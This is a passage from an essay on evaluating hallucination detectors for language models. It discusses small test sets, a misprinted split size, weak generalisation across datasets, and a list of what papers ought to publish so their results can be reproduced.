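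The test sets are also small. With 193 test questions, an AUROC of 0.80 has an uncertainty of at least 0.06 either way, so models with similar scores could easily change order. The printed training set size of 597 must be wrong, because 597 and 193 add up to 790, but there are only 772 questions in total. It is probably a misprint for 579, which is exactly 75% of 772.

Changing the dataset can reduce a detector's performance more than changing the language. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that all the detectors it analyzed performed close to random on data unlike their training data. Some other papers report better transfer. For example, Tan and colleagues' probes kept much of their performance when trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ. Both datasets contain short factual questions, so they may be more alike. A claim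 that a probe "generalizes" is hard to assess unless the paper describes how the training and test datasets differ.

### What a paper must publish

Differences in protocol have made published scores hard to combine. Santilli, Xiong and colleagues observed in *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks* that results from different papers often cannot be compared and sometimes conflict. A shared benchmark would help, but Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that no existing benchmark has all the properties they consider necessary.

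In the meantime, papers can publish enough for others to repeat or correct their results:

- **Answers and scores.** This means the text of every answer and every extra sample, along with each detector's score for it. The paper should also state whether a high score means more risk or less, and that the researchers decided this before seeing the results.
- **Labels.** Each answer needs its final label, the judge's original reply and any human marks. If people checked only a sample, readers need to know how the researchers chose it.
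- **The judge.** A name such as "GPT-4o-mini" can cover several versions, so the paper should give the exact one, with the full prompt and decoding settings.
- **Decoding settings.** These include the answering model's version and prompt, any solved examples, the temperature, the number of samples and the length limit.
- **The refusal rule.** The number of refusals should appear next to the rule, ideally with the AUROC when refusals are left out.
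- **Splits and seeds.** Lists of question identifiers are better than percentages, and would have resolved the 597 in *CrossHallu*. Papers should also report the random seeds, the number of runs and the data used to choose each cut-off.

Standard disclosure forms don't guarantee that papers report details such as error bars or annotator instructions. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, answered "yes" to a question about error bars and whether results come from a single run. In the section they cite, they report that most results come from a single run but give no error bars. They also said they hadn't reproduced their annotators' instructions because they followed guidelines from another paper.

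If researchers can release only one file, it should contain the answers, scores and labels. Readers could then correct a reversed score, exclude refusals or compare answers of equal length without running a model. A new judge could also grade the answers years later, even those from a closed model that nobody can run because its provider has withdrawn it.
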